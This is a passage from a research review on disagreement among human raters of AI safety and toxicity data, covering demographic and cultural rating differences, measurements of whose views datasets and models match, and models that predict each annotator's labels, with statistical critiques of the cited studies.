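Women in group A are twice as likely as women in group B to call the conversation unsafe, even though neither group and neither gender is stricter overall.

Homan and colleagues found a similar pattern in the two parts of DICES combined. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect on its own, but South Asian women were more likely than white raters to call conversations unsafe, and East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than white men to do so. The result for South Asian women may partly reflect country, because many raters lived in India and the statistical model included race but not country.

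Some differences between groups of raters depended on the severity of the harm. Among Indigenous raters, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones. Among white raters, it rose by 11 percentage points. But there were only 10 Indigenous raters, in a category that ranged from Alaska Natives to Pacific Islanders. Adding combined attributes to the model also left its predictive power roughly unchanged.

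In DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else. A result above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. Gen Z raters as a whole scored 1.04, but Black Gen Z raters scored 1.39. With so many combinations to test, some will stand out by chance. After a correction for this, only the results for Black Gen Z and Black millennial raters remained statistically significant.

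Differences between groups also depended on the type of harm. The researchers simulated ordinary safety checks by repeatedly drawing a panel of five raters from one group and another five from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, South Asian, Latino and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other panel tended to consider safe. The differences were mostly smaller for violent and sexually explicit images.

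### Culture in addition to demographics

Raters in one country may be younger or more often male than raters in another, so demographics could explain a difference in ratings between countries. Saakyan and colleagues searched 1,062 records for safety datasets that would let them check this. Only eight datasets reported both demographics and country, including D3CODE, DICES-990, DIVE and the dataset from Lee and colleagues.

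They assigned raters to cultural zones on the Inglehart–Welzel map. This map uses answers to the World Values Survey to place countries on two axes, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression values. For each dataset, they fitted a model with rater strictness, item severity and demographics, then tested whether adding the cultural zone improved it.

Adding raters' cultural zone to the model reduced the unexplained variation between raters in six of the eight datasets. The average reduction across all eight was 4.6%, but this depends heavily on CulturalFrames, where the reduction was 18.5%. Without it, the average is 2.7%. Each culture's raters in CulturalFrames judged their own set of images, so the model can't reliably separate the effect of stricter raters from that of worse images. Zone added nothing in DIVE, perhaps because all the raters lived in the US or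 Britain and the model already included their ethnicity.

Saakyan and colleagues also estimated how many unsafe items a team would miss if it left out part of the world. They divided the map into four quadrants and looked for items that a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably call unsafe. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items met this test when the probability had to be above 0.5, and about 3% did when it had to be above 0.7.

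Some of the 10% is noise, because the method accepts quadrants with as few as three raters. If two of three raters in one quadrant call an item unsafe and none of three in another do, the method gives a probability of 0.6875 × 0.9375, or 0.64, and flags the item. If there were no cultural difference and every rater had a 40% chance of calling the item unsafe, comparing two quadrants of three raters would still produce a flag about 21% of the time at the lower threshold and 3% at the higher one. False alarms are rarer in practice, because quadrants often have more raters and many items are less contested.

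### Translation, rating habits and recruitment

D3CODE, DICES and the dataset from Lee and colleagues avoid translation by using only English, so their raters in countries such as Egypt or Brazil are people with good English, who may differ from their compatriots. Asking for fluency also doesn't guarantee understanding. Davani and colleagues found that participants in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose "I do not understand this message" about 6% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% elsewhere. Native speakers are unlikely to have understood less, so some non-native speakers may have guessed.

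Translating the items would create other problems. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had native speakers translate 500 prompts into 12 South Asian languages, gave them to ten AI models, and used another model to judge the answers. The verdict was the same in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. This is a strict test, because even if each language independently matched the usual verdict 84% of the time, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. The study can't separate the effect of translation from the models' weaker command of some languages, and it contains no human ratings of safety across countries.

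Rating habits are harder to rule out. If people in one country avoid the top of a scale, they will look more tolerant than they are. In their main test, Saakyan and colleagues model the effect of a cultural zone as a fixed amount added to every rating from that zone, and a difference in rating habits would produce the same effect. Habits could also inflate the link between moral values and offence in D3CODE, since someone who tends to pick high numbers would score high on both.

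Davani and colleagues gave half of their participants a definition of "extremely offensive" language, and regional differences were smaller in that half but did not disappear. Lee and colleagues had annotators choose "hate", "non-hate" or "I don't know" instead of a point on a scale. This removes any preference for the middle or ends of a scale, but people can still draw the line between hate and non-hate in different places. Disagreement is more likely to be real when each group considers some comments unsafe that the other does not. Of the 485 D3CODE comments that only one quadrant considered unsafe, 289 were unsafe only to the traditional, survival-oriented quadrant, and 126 only to the secular, self-expressive one. A tendency for one quadrant to give higher ratings overall can't explain both groups of comments, though chance may explain some of each.

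Differences in recruitment make Lee and colleagues' comparison of countries particularly hard to interpret. Their five national panels agreed unanimously on 56.2% of 1,580 posts. To check whether chance could explain the disagreement, the researchers formed random panels from all five countries, and these agreed with one another more than the national panels did. They recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk, Singaporeans on Tictag, and everyone else on Prolific. Singapore's labels tended to differ most from the others, and either the country or the platform could be the reason.

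Recruiting through a single platform can still produce an unusual pool of annotators. Chinese participants in D3CODE gave by far the lowest ratings, and more than two-thirds of them were aged 30 to 50, a much higher share than in any other country. When Davani and colleagues left China out, the regional differences remained, but countries culturally closer to the US now gave significantly lower ratings (p = 0.005, compared with 0.18 with China included).

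Checks for careless raters can miss some of them or flag sincere raters by mistake. D3CODE's five control comments were all plainly inoffensive, so they would catch people who clicked high numbers at random but not people who chose "not offensive at all" every time. The DICES researchers looked for raters who worked too fast, repeated the same answer or disagreed unusually often with everyone else, and inspected their answers by hand before removing anyone. The disagreement criterion could single out people with sincere minority views, whose judgements the dataset was meant to capture.

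## Measuring whose views a dataset or model matches

Outsiders can measure whose views a dataset or model matches by giving the same items to new people, recording who those people are, and comparing their answers with the dataset's labels or the model's outputs. They can do this even when they know nothing about the people who labelled the training data, which is often the case, as with Perspective API. A person's positionality is their perspective as shaped by identity, background and experience, and researchers use the same term for the perspective a dataset or model matches best. In the best-known measurements, the closest matches were with young, white, college-educated people from English-speaking countries. Some of the gaps between groups are small enough to result from having too few ratings, but others are too large to explain that way.

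### Relabelling 300 items with volunteers

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) examined two datasets, Social Chemistry and Dynahate, and several models. Social Chemistry contains ratings of how acceptable people find everyday conduct, such as telling a woman what to do. Dynahate consists of hateful and harmless posts written by annotators. The researchers chose 300 items from each dataset and favoured difficult ones. From Social Chemistry they took items on which the public was expected to split about evenly, and from Dynahate they took items from rounds in which annotators wrote subtle, implicit hate.

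Volunteers relabelled the items on LabintheWild, a website where participants learn about themselves instead of being paid. The question in the hate-speech study was "Do you and AI agree on what is hate speech?" Participants had to name the country where they had lived longest, and could also give their age, education, religion and other details. They then judged 25 situations or 15 posts, depending on the study. By May 2023, 1,096 people from 87 countries had provided 16,299 annotations.

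Santy and colleagues coded "hate speech" as 1, "not sure" as 0 and "not hate speech" as −1. They averaged each group's answers to each item and calculated the correlation (r) between those averages and the dataset's labels or a model's outputs. Because they tested 49 groups, they applied a Bonferroni correction, dividing the significance threshold of 0.001 by 49, so a correlation needed a p-value below about 0.00002. They then ranked the groups by r.

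This correction guards against mistaking a chance correlation for a real one, but it doesn't test whether a group's correlation differs from that of the group ranked just below it. The website also showed participants how an AI system and people from their own country had answered each item, which may have influenced their later answers.

### Which groups matched best

The table shows correlations for Social Chemistry and two models that judged the same situations. Delphi was built for moral judgements, and GPT-4 was then OpenAI's leading general model. The country groups follow the World Values Survey's cultural zones, so "Confucian" covers places such as China, Japan and South Korea.

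| Where participants had lived longest | Annotations | Social Chemistry | Delphi | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| African-Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

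White participants (0.73), people with a college education (0.74) and people in their twenties (0.74) also had the highest correlations with Social Chemistry in their demographic categories. Dynahate's labels correlated at 0.70 with those of participants from English-speaking countries and at 0.69 with those of white participants. Santy and colleagues concluded that datasets and models mostly match the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people.

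"Western" is too broad a description of these results. Protestant Europe ranks well below the Confucian countries on Social Chemistry, and Delphi matches the Baltic countries best. "English-speaking" fits the datasets better, although the Confucian countries come within 0.01 of the English-speaking ones on Social Chemistry.

Perspective API's scores for the Dynahate posts are an exception to the pattern for ethnicity, which the website recorded only for people in the US. The correlation was lowest for White participants (0.29), compared with 0.32 for Black, 0.35 for Asian and 0.39 for Latino participants. But the service matched none of the larger groups well, as in the earlier pilot by Sap and colleagues. Even for participants from English-speaking countries, the correlation was only 0.33.

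Several of the highest correlations are based on very few annotations. Dynahate's best match by country is with residents of West and South Asia, a zone that includes India, but that correlation of 0.77 is based on 21 annotations. When the researchers instead grouped people by where they had lived longest, the same zone had 116 annotations and a correlation of 0.34.

### How scarce ratings lower a correlation

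Small groups face a more systematic problem. A single rating partly reflects one person's taste, mood or misreading, and averaging only a few ratings leaves much of this noise in. The noise pulls r towards zero even if two groups hold identical views on average. Statisticians call the effect attenuation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the group's averages × reliability of the labels)

Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a second set of ratings from the same population would reproduce the first. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings from the reliability of one rating, ρ:

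reliability of the average = kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The formula predicts a reliability of 0.946 for Wong and Paritosh's averages of 13 ratings per word pair, close to the 0.940 they measured.

Participants from English-speaking countries gave about 28 Social Chemistry ratings per item, and their average ratings have a correlation of 0.76 with the dataset's labels. Latin American participants gave 281 ratings, about one per item if spread evenly over all 300 items, and their correlation is 0.45. Scarce ratings could account for almost all of this gap. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.4, slightly below the alpha of 0.51 among participants from English-speaking countries, an average of 28 has a reliability of 0.949. The reliability of the dataset's labels is the same for both groups and cancels out. A group with the same views as the English-speaking participants but only one rating per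 item would therefore show a correlation of 0.76 × √(0.4/0.949), or 0.49.

The same reasoning doesn't work for the Confucian countries. Their 528 ratings would be fewer than two per item, which should limit their correlation to about 0.58, but it was 0.75.

The p-values in the appendix to Santy and colleagues resolve the puzzle, because the number of items each group rated can be calculated from r and the p-value. Latin Americans seem to have rated only about 56 of the 300 items, with five ratings per item, and participants from Confucian countries about 86, with six per item. The website deliberately showed people some items that others from their group had already rated, which may be why the ratings were concentrated on so few items. The next table repeats the calculation with these estimates, still assuming a reliability of 0.4.

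| Group | Comparison group and its r | Ratings per item | r expected from identical views | Published r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian countries | English-speaking countries, 0.76 | 6 on 86 items | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Latin America | English-speaking countries, 0.76 | 5 on 56 items | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Non-native English speakers | Native speakers, 0.76 | 9 on 245 items | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Black participants | White participants, 0.73 | 2 on 240 items | 0.59 | 0.61 |
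| People aged 30–40 | People aged 20–30, 0.74 | 3 on 270 items | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The small number of ratings is enough to explain the gap between Black and white participants on Social Chemistry. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed reliability, since using each group's own alpha instead of 0.4 raises the expected figure only to 0.63. Social Chemistry's labels also correlate better with the ratings of people in their twenties than with those of people in their thirties, even though most of its annotators were in their thirties and Santy and colleagues argue that datasets tend to match their original annotators. That difference disappears after accounting for the number of ratings.

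The gap for non-native English speakers is harder to attribute to chance. With about 245 items, the margin of error around 0.62 runs from roughly 0.54 to 0.69, which excludes the expected 0.72. Different values or difficulty with the English wording could explain the gap.

Latin America's correlation is also lower than expected from scarce ratings alone, but the evidence is weaker. Its margin of error, about 0.21 to 0.64, ends just below the expected 0.68, and the lowest correlation among nine regions is probably low partly by chance. The English-speaking group's correlation on the same 56 items would be a fairer benchmark, but the published results don't include it.

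### Limits of the method and later checks

Santy and colleagues published each group's alpha but did not use it to correct the correlations. They warned that results from small groups may not generalise, and acknowledged that their volunteers all had internet access and chose to take part. They also noted that averages hide disagreement within a group, and that analysing one attribute at a time misses combinations such as race and gender. They suggested that a person's attitudes might capture positionality better than demographics do.

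*Label from Somewhere* (2026) takes that criticism further. It objects to treating positionality as a fixed demographic attribute and to inferring it afterwards from patterns of disagreement, because annotators get little say either way. It proposes that annotators explain how their position shapes each judgement. These explanations could show why two people from the same group disagree, though annotators may not know what influenced them.

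Saakyan and colleagues also reanalysed the LabintheWild hate-speech ratings, as one of eight datasets. Neither demographics (p = 0.069) nor cultural zone (p = 0.344) significantly improved the fit of their model. This is a poor test of country differences, because the researchers dropped everyone with no recorded ethnicity. The website had asked only people in the US about ethnicity, so 97% of the raters in the reanalysis came from one cultural zone. The test also compares how high or low groups rate overall, and two groups could be equally strict even if one matches the dataset's labels much better.

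In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash label posts from five datasets, including the LabintheWild one. They directly tested whether the models' labels correlated more strongly with some groups' labels than with others'. The only difference that appeared in all five datasets was that the models matched white annotators better than Black ones. On the LabintheWild posts, GPT-4o mini's labels correlated at 0.66 with white participants' averages and at 0.41 with Black participants' averages. Results for women and men, and for Asian annotators, varied between datasets.

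Attenuation could still explain this consistency, because White annotators outnumbered Black annotators in every dataset and scarce ratings would lower the correlations for Black annotators each time. A second analysis avoids this problem by comparing the models' labels with each individual annotator's and counting exact matches. White annotators still matched the models more often, so scarce ratings are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

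Demographics nevertheless explained very little about which annotations matched a model's. The pseudo-R², a rough counterpart of the share of variation explained, was 0.015. It rose to 0.213 when Alipour and colleagues added the difficulty of the post and the annotator's strictness and agreement with their own group. Some of the increase is built in, because the researchers calculated all three measures from the labels they were trying to explain. For instance, if a model usually gives middling answers, annotators close to their group's average will tend to match it.

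### Comparing models with opinion surveys

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Each poll typically had thousands of respondents, giving far more answers per question than a volunteer website can collect, so attenuation matters much less. The paper compared the answers of 60 US demographic groups with those of nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now old.

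They gave each model a question and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. They then compared these probabilities with the shares of people who chose each answer:

alignment = 1 − (distance between the two distributions ÷ largest possible distance)

The distance is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the answer scale. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always chooses the next option is one step away out of a possible three, so it scores 0.67, while a model that always chooses "not at all" scores 0. Unlike a correlation, this measure penalises a model that is consistently too harsh or too lenient. The final score is the average over all questions.

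Even the least typical of the 60 groups matched the US public better than any of the nine models did. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, tended to be closest to moderate and lower-income people. OpenAI's models that were trained further on human feedback were closer to liberal, educated and wealthier people. The most recent, text-davinci-003, scored 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with very conservative people. Every model scored low with people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

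The poor match was partly due to overconfidence. For most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one answer. For example, it put more than 99% on approving of Joe Biden. A model can therefore choose the most common answer among Democrats and still match them poorly, because Democrats don't all agree. Santurkar and colleagues also found that the same model sided with conservatives on religion, so a single "liberal" score hides differences between topics. They caution against treating the scores as targets, since a model that matched a group perfectly would also reproduce its prejudices.

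A model with no clear preference can also produce a misleading match. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 US census questions to 43 models. Many models favoured whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers averaged over different answer orders, the models' answers moved towards an even split, whatever the question.

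A model that splits 50–50 between two answers will score 0.95 with a group that divides 55–45 and 0.60 with a group that divides 90–10, even though this is no evidence that it matches either group's views. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found across several surveys that models seemed closest to the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. Santurkar and colleagues had earlier repeated their analysis with the answers in different orders and got similar results. That check deals with a preference for the letter A, but it can't remove the advantage of groups with evenly spread answers.

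### Newer models and annotators

The same distance measure works for annotation when enough people have rated each item. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) applied it to 23 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models, including versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. The models rated the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments on five-point scales.

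Two groups can give a comment the same average rating even when their ratings are distributed differently. Four men and four women rated the offensiveness of a comment about abortion laws. Two men chose the second point on the scale and two chose the third. Two women chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest. Both groups have the same average, so Santy and colleagues' method would treat them as identical. The distance measure compares the whole distributions and gives a similarity of 0.75.

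When the researchers didn't tell the models whom to represent, all the base models and most of the instruction-tuned models were closer to white annotators than to Black or Asian ones. The average gap between white and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models. On a five-point scale, a gap of 0.047 is equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability by one point. Every model was closest to college-educated annotators across the three tasks combined. The gap between women and men was below 0.01. Base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, but most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

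These results are more reliable than the 2023 ranking because Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same number of annotators per item from each group. The gaps shrank, but the order stayed the same for instruction-tuned models and for most base models. Scarce ratings had therefore exaggerated the differences but didn't account for all of them.

Their check for answer-order bias is less convincing. They kept the answers in a fixed order and noted that the models' favourite option, the first, was also the most common human choice. The match could reflect either good judgement or a preference for whichever option comes first. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, and the study did not include the leading commercial systems. The researchers also asked the models to imitate particular groups, which is different from testing whose views they match by default.

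### The Ghost Annotator

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, propose a method that doesn't require people to have rated the same items. It starts with a score for the mismatch between a model's probabilities and one person's label:

mismatch = [(1 − probability of the person's label)² + sum of the squared probabilities of the other labels] ÷ number of labels

If a model gives 80% probability to "not offensive" and 5% to each of four other labels, the mismatch score is 0.01 for someone who chose "not offensive" and 0.31 for someone who chose "extremely offensive". The researchers summarise each annotator's scores by the values below which a quarter, half and three-quarters of them fall. They summarise the model in the same way, but use only its "ghost predictions", where it predicted a label that no human gave the item. The model's three values are the "Ghost Annotator".

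They then compared four small Llama and Qwen models with annotators from Davani and colleagues' 21-country study of offensiveness. For each of ten combinations of age, gender and region, they calculated the share of its members who were among the quarter of annotators nearest to the Ghost Annotator. A group with no special similarity to the model would have a share of about 0.25.

The closest group was Indian men aged 30 to 50 for one Llama model (0.34), women of the same age in Oceania for a larger Llama model (0.35), and young men from Arab countries for a Qwen model (0.29). The share for young men from sub-Saharan Africa ranged from 0.13 to 0.27.

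When Lai and colleagues built the Ghost Annotator from three other datasets, this variation almost vanished. All four models now appeared least similar to young sub-Saharan African men (about 0.22) and most similar to women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania (about 0.29). The researchers suggest that the models' training texts share a bias. But the groups had only 169 and 133 people, so both shares are only about one standard error from 0.25, well within the range expected by chance. Repeating the comparison with the same annotators adds little evidence. The near-identical results across models and tasks may also mean that the measure barely depends on which model is tested.

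The meaning of closeness to the Ghost Annotator is also unclear. The three numbers measure the size of a person's mismatches with the model but don't show which posts they involve, so two people who disagree with each other about every post could have the same three numbers. Because the Ghost Annotator is built only from predictions that every human rejected, an annotator could be close to it by often disagreeing with the model. Lai and colleagues treat closeness as a sign of alignment, yet they also say the method can identify the moderators a model "least resembles".

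## Models that predict each annotator's label

A developer can train a model to predict how each annotator would label an item. These models usually predict an annotator's labels better than models given only the text, as long as the annotator has already labelled other items. They are much less useful for annotators whose labels they haven't been given, and part of what they learn may just be how strict each annotator is.

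### From items to pairs

An ordinary classifier learns one label per item. If xᵢ is an item and mᵢ is its majority label, training minimises

loss = −Σ log P(mᵢ | xᵢ), summed over all items

The loss is small when the model gives the majority label a high probability. An annotator-specific model instead learns the label yᵢⱼ that annotator j gave to item i:

loss = −Σ log P(yᵢⱼ | xᵢ, aⱼ), summed over all pairs of item and annotator that have a label

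Here aⱼ is whatever the model receives about the annotator, such as an ID number, questionnaire answers or past labels.

Individual labels can also be more consistent than majority labels. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) imagine two sentences that contain the same phrase but are labelled by different annotators. If most of the first group find the phrase offensive and most of the second don't, the majority labels contradict each other even when each annotator is consistent.

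Soft labels are a compromise that records only the share of annotators who chose each label. A comment with three votes for "toxic" and two for "not toxic" has a soft label of 60% and 40%, and its loss is

−0.6 log P(toxic) − 0.4 log P(not toxic)

Removing aⱼ from the second formula above gives the same expression multiplied by five, the number of votes. So a soft-label model can learn that a comment will split annotators three to two, but not which three will object. Averaging an annotator-specific model's predictions produces a soft label, but the individual predictions can't be recovered from that label.

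### The Kumar dataset

Much of this research relies on the toxicity ratings that Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) published with *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. In that study, 17,280 Mechanical Turk workers in the US rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each worker usually rated 20 comments. The workers also answered questions about their demographics, their experience of harassment and their views on toxic content.

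Half of the comments had Perspective scores between 0.5 and 0.8, the range in which people had disagreed most in a pilot. Only 15% of comments received five identical ratings. The researchers chose five raters per comment after another pilot, in which ten people rated each comment. For 78% of comments in that pilot, the share of raters who found the comment at least moderately toxic after five ratings was within 10% of the share after all ten. This comparison overstates how well five raters do, because the ten ratings include the first five.

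Each group of five people rated the same 20 comments, so someone who took the survey once shares comments with only four others. A table of all comments and annotators would have a rating in only one of every 3,456 cells. A model therefore can't learn much by directly comparing annotators and has to find patterns in how each person responds to different texts.

Kumar and colleagues tried a simple form of personalisation, giving each person their own cut-off on Perspective's toxicity score. They report that this improved accuracy by 86% on average, compared with 22% for a cut-off shared by a demographic group. A personal cut-off makes Perspective stricter or more lenient, but it can't change which of two comments Perspective scores as more toxic.

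### One output layer per annotator

Davani and colleagues used BERT, an early language model from Google, to turn each post into a list of 768 numbers. Each annotator has a separate output layer that weighs these numbers to give a probability for each label. Training adjusts BERT using everyone's labels and each output layer using only its own annotator's labels.

The researchers tested this design on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts for hate speech, each labelling about 4,807. To compare the design with an ordinary classifier, the researchers took a majority vote of the predicted labels. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and balances the share of flagged posts that have the label against the share of posts with the label that the model flags.

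| Model | F1 for the majority label | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 |
| A separate model for each annotator | 53.5 | 158.4 |
| Shared BERT, one output layer per annotator | 59.5 | 22.3 |

The shared model scored 63.2 on individual labels. The researchers didn't test the ordinary classifier on them, so the result doesn't show how much distinguishing between annotators improved the predictions.

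Its predictions did help identify contested posts. The variance among the predicted labels, which can't exceed 0.25, averaged 0.049 when the model predicted the majority label correctly and 0.170 when it didn't. A platform could use this variance to decide which posts to send to a human moderator.

A model with a separate output layer for each annotator needs many labels from each one. On an emotion dataset with 82 annotators, this design beat the ordinary classifier for only two of six emotions. Twenty-nine annotators had given fewer than 1,000 labels each. Annotators marked "fear" in only 1.6% of cases on average, so even 1,000 labels would contain only about 16 examples of it. When Davani and colleagues left out those 29 annotators, the design beat the ordinary classifier for four of six emotions, though most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

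In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski and colleagues extended the design to 5,002 annotators from the Kumar dataset, who had given about 22 labels each. With two possible labels, each annotator's output layer has roughly 1,500 adjustable numbers, far more than 22 labels can determine. The models easily beat a baseline that always predicts "toxic". But the researchers didn't compare them with a model given only the text, so it is unclear whether the layers learned anything about individuals.

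### Learned annotator embeddings

Another option is to give all annotators the same output layer and represent each person by an embedding, a list of numbers that the model adjusts during training. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, add the annotator's embedding f(a) to the text's embedding e(x) and pass the sum to the output layer. Their training objective has three parts:

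loss = prediction loss + λ × (size of the embeddings) + α × (contrastive loss)

The second part keeps annotators' embeddings small, so that a few labels can't push one to an extreme position. The third pulls two annotators' embeddings together when they give the same text the same label, and pushes them apart when the labels differ.

The researchers scored the predictions in two ways. Annotator-level F1 is the average of each person's F1 score, so someone with ten labels counts as much as someone with 1,000. Overall F1 pools all the labels, which favours models that do well on the most active annotators.

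| Dataset (average labels per annotator) | Score | Trained on majority labels | Separate output layers | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets (60) | Annotator-level F1 | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| | Overall F1 | 72.0 | 74.2 | 77.4 |
| Irony (192) | Annotator-level F1 | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| | Overall F1 | 60.2 | 66.8 | 66.2 |
| Tweets from Sap, Card and colleagues (35) | Annotator-level F1 | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |
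| | Overall F1 | 72.0 | 77.7 | 80.0 |

Separate output layers give a higher overall F1 than the majority-label model but a lower annotator-level F1, because they predict poorly for annotators with few labels. Embeddings do better on both scores, although their annotator-level advantage on irony is within the variation between runs.

The embeddings may capture less about people than these scores suggest. If the output layer is a single linear one, as Mokhberian and colleagues describe it, the score for "offensive" is

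w · (e(x) + f(a)) + b = w · e(x) + w · f(a) + b

The term w · f(a) is one number per annotator and doesn't depend on the text. With two possible labels, the model therefore ranks all tweets in the same order for everyone and gives each person a different cut-off, much like the personal thresholds on Perspective's score. It can't represent the pattern in *Annotators with Attitudes*, where conservatives were more lenient than others about anti-Black posts and stricter about swearing. A model with a separate output layer for each annotator could represent this pattern, given enough labels.

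Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) avoid this limit in *You Are What You Annotate* by adding the annotator's embedding before the language model processes the text, with a weight that depends on the text. The model can then learn that an annotator is strict about one subject and relaxed about another. They also tried a second embedding, which averages the labels the annotator gave to other items to summarise how often that person uses each label.

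With BERT, the two embeddings together raised accuracy on a sentiment dataset from 47.1% to 64.6%. On emotions, the annotator embedding alone raised it from 63.0% to 70.0%. On the offensive tweets, the largest gain was from 75.1% to 76.7%. Annotators gave an average of 41 labels each in the sentiment dataset and 2,361 in the emotion dataset, so the size of the gain depends on more than the number of labels.

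### Predicting the ratings of the group a comment targets

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, use a model to predict how an annotator would rate a comment from 0 to 4. The model takes as input a few sentences about the annotator's demographics, internet use and views on toxic comments, followed by the comment. A second model predicts which group the comment targets, and the system averages the predicted ratings of annotators who belong to that group. Fleisig and colleagues argue that members of the target group are the most affected and usually have the most relevant experience, so a moderator should know when they disagree with the majority.

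On the Kumar dataset, the descriptions reduced the average error in predicting an individual's rating from 0.88 to 0.69 points, and the error in predicting the target group's average rating from 0.76 to 0.59. With five raters per comment, that group average may come from only one or two people. The second model is also a weak point, because in a check of 100 comments it named exactly the right groups for 58% and at least partly the right ones for 81%.

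When the model's only other input was the text, adding the annotator's ID number made predictions slightly worse, with an error of 0.92. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that their language model makes poor use of arbitrary numbers. IDs can help in other designs, since the recommender-style model behind jury learning used them and reached an error of 0.61 on the same dataset.

### Past labels and value profiles

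A language model can also predict a person's next label from examples of their past ones. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared this with a method in which a language model first summarises the examples as a "value profile", a short description of the values that would explain them. A second model, trained for this task, then reads the profile and a new item and gives a probability for each possible rating.

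They measured how much each kind of information helps by the fall in the model's loss:

information = loss without knowing anything about the rater − loss with the information

An annotator's past labels helped prediction most. Profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro kept over 70% of that benefit in all four large datasets. A person can also read a profile and object to it, which isn't possible with an embedding. Profiles from smaller models worked less well and gave no significant benefit on DICES.

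The researchers also looked for a small set of profiles that could replace each rater's own. On DICES, assigning each rater to one of two profiles kept 60% of the benefit of past labels, so raters of chatbot safety may fall into a few groups. On the Kumar dataset, eight profiles kept much less of the benefit, either because raters differ in more ways there or because the method missed the best groupings.

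### New annotators

The designs differ most in how they handle someone who has just joined the pool.

| Design | Average labels per annotator in the tests | What a new annotator must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Separate output layers (Davani and colleagues) | 2,371 to 4,807 | Enough labels to train a new layer |
| Embeddings (Mokhberian and colleagues, Deng and colleagues) | 24 to 2,361 | Enough labels to train a new embedding |
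| Description in words (Fleisig and colleagues) | About 20 | Questionnaire answers |
| Past labels or a value profile (Sorensen and colleagues) | 43 to 406 | A few labels, with no retraining |

Embeddings don't help predict the labels of people who are absent from the training data. When Deng and colleagues tested their models on new annotators, accuracy on the sentiment dataset was 43.9% with text alone and between 37.0% and 40.8% with embeddings. The embeddings brought no improvement on the other four datasets with many annotators.

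Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, found the same contrast with a larger language model, Llama 3 8B. They put the annotator's ID number in front of each text and trained the model on five datasets. The ID improved predictions in every dataset for annotators in the training data, but for new annotators, both the ID and a list of their demographics made almost no difference.

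Describing an annotator to the model in words requires no labels from that person, but there is little evidence that this works for new people. Fleisig and colleagues split the data by comment, so most people in their test set had probably also rated comments in the training set. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of questionnaire answers belonged to more than one person. The model could therefore have learned to recognise individuals from their answers.

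The evidence is strongest for predicting an annotator's labels from examples of their past labels. Sorensen and colleagues trained on half of the annotators and tested on the other half, and including these examples significantly improved predictions in all four large datasets.

### The 2025 shared task

In the Learning With Disagreements competition, teams train models on the same data and the organisers score their predictions against held-back labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the third edition, which asked teams to predict both soft labels and each annotator's label.

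The two tasks need different measures because a system can get the soft label exactly right and still mispredict individual annotators. In one item, Steve says "hi!" and the other person replies "hi". Four annotators rated the sarcasm of the reply as 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a six-point scale. A system that predicts 1, 1, 3 and 2 has the correct soft label, because in both sets half the ratings are 1 and a quarter each are 2 and 3. But it is two points off for the second and third annotators, so its average error is one point, or 0.2 after dividing by the five-point range of the scale.

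The table gives errors on individual labels, so lower is better. For sarcasm and paraphrase, the figures are average distances, like the 0.2 above. For irony, they are the share of wrong labels. In the inference task, annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the figures are a version of the error rate that allows several labels per answer.

| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
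|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL (first overall) | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
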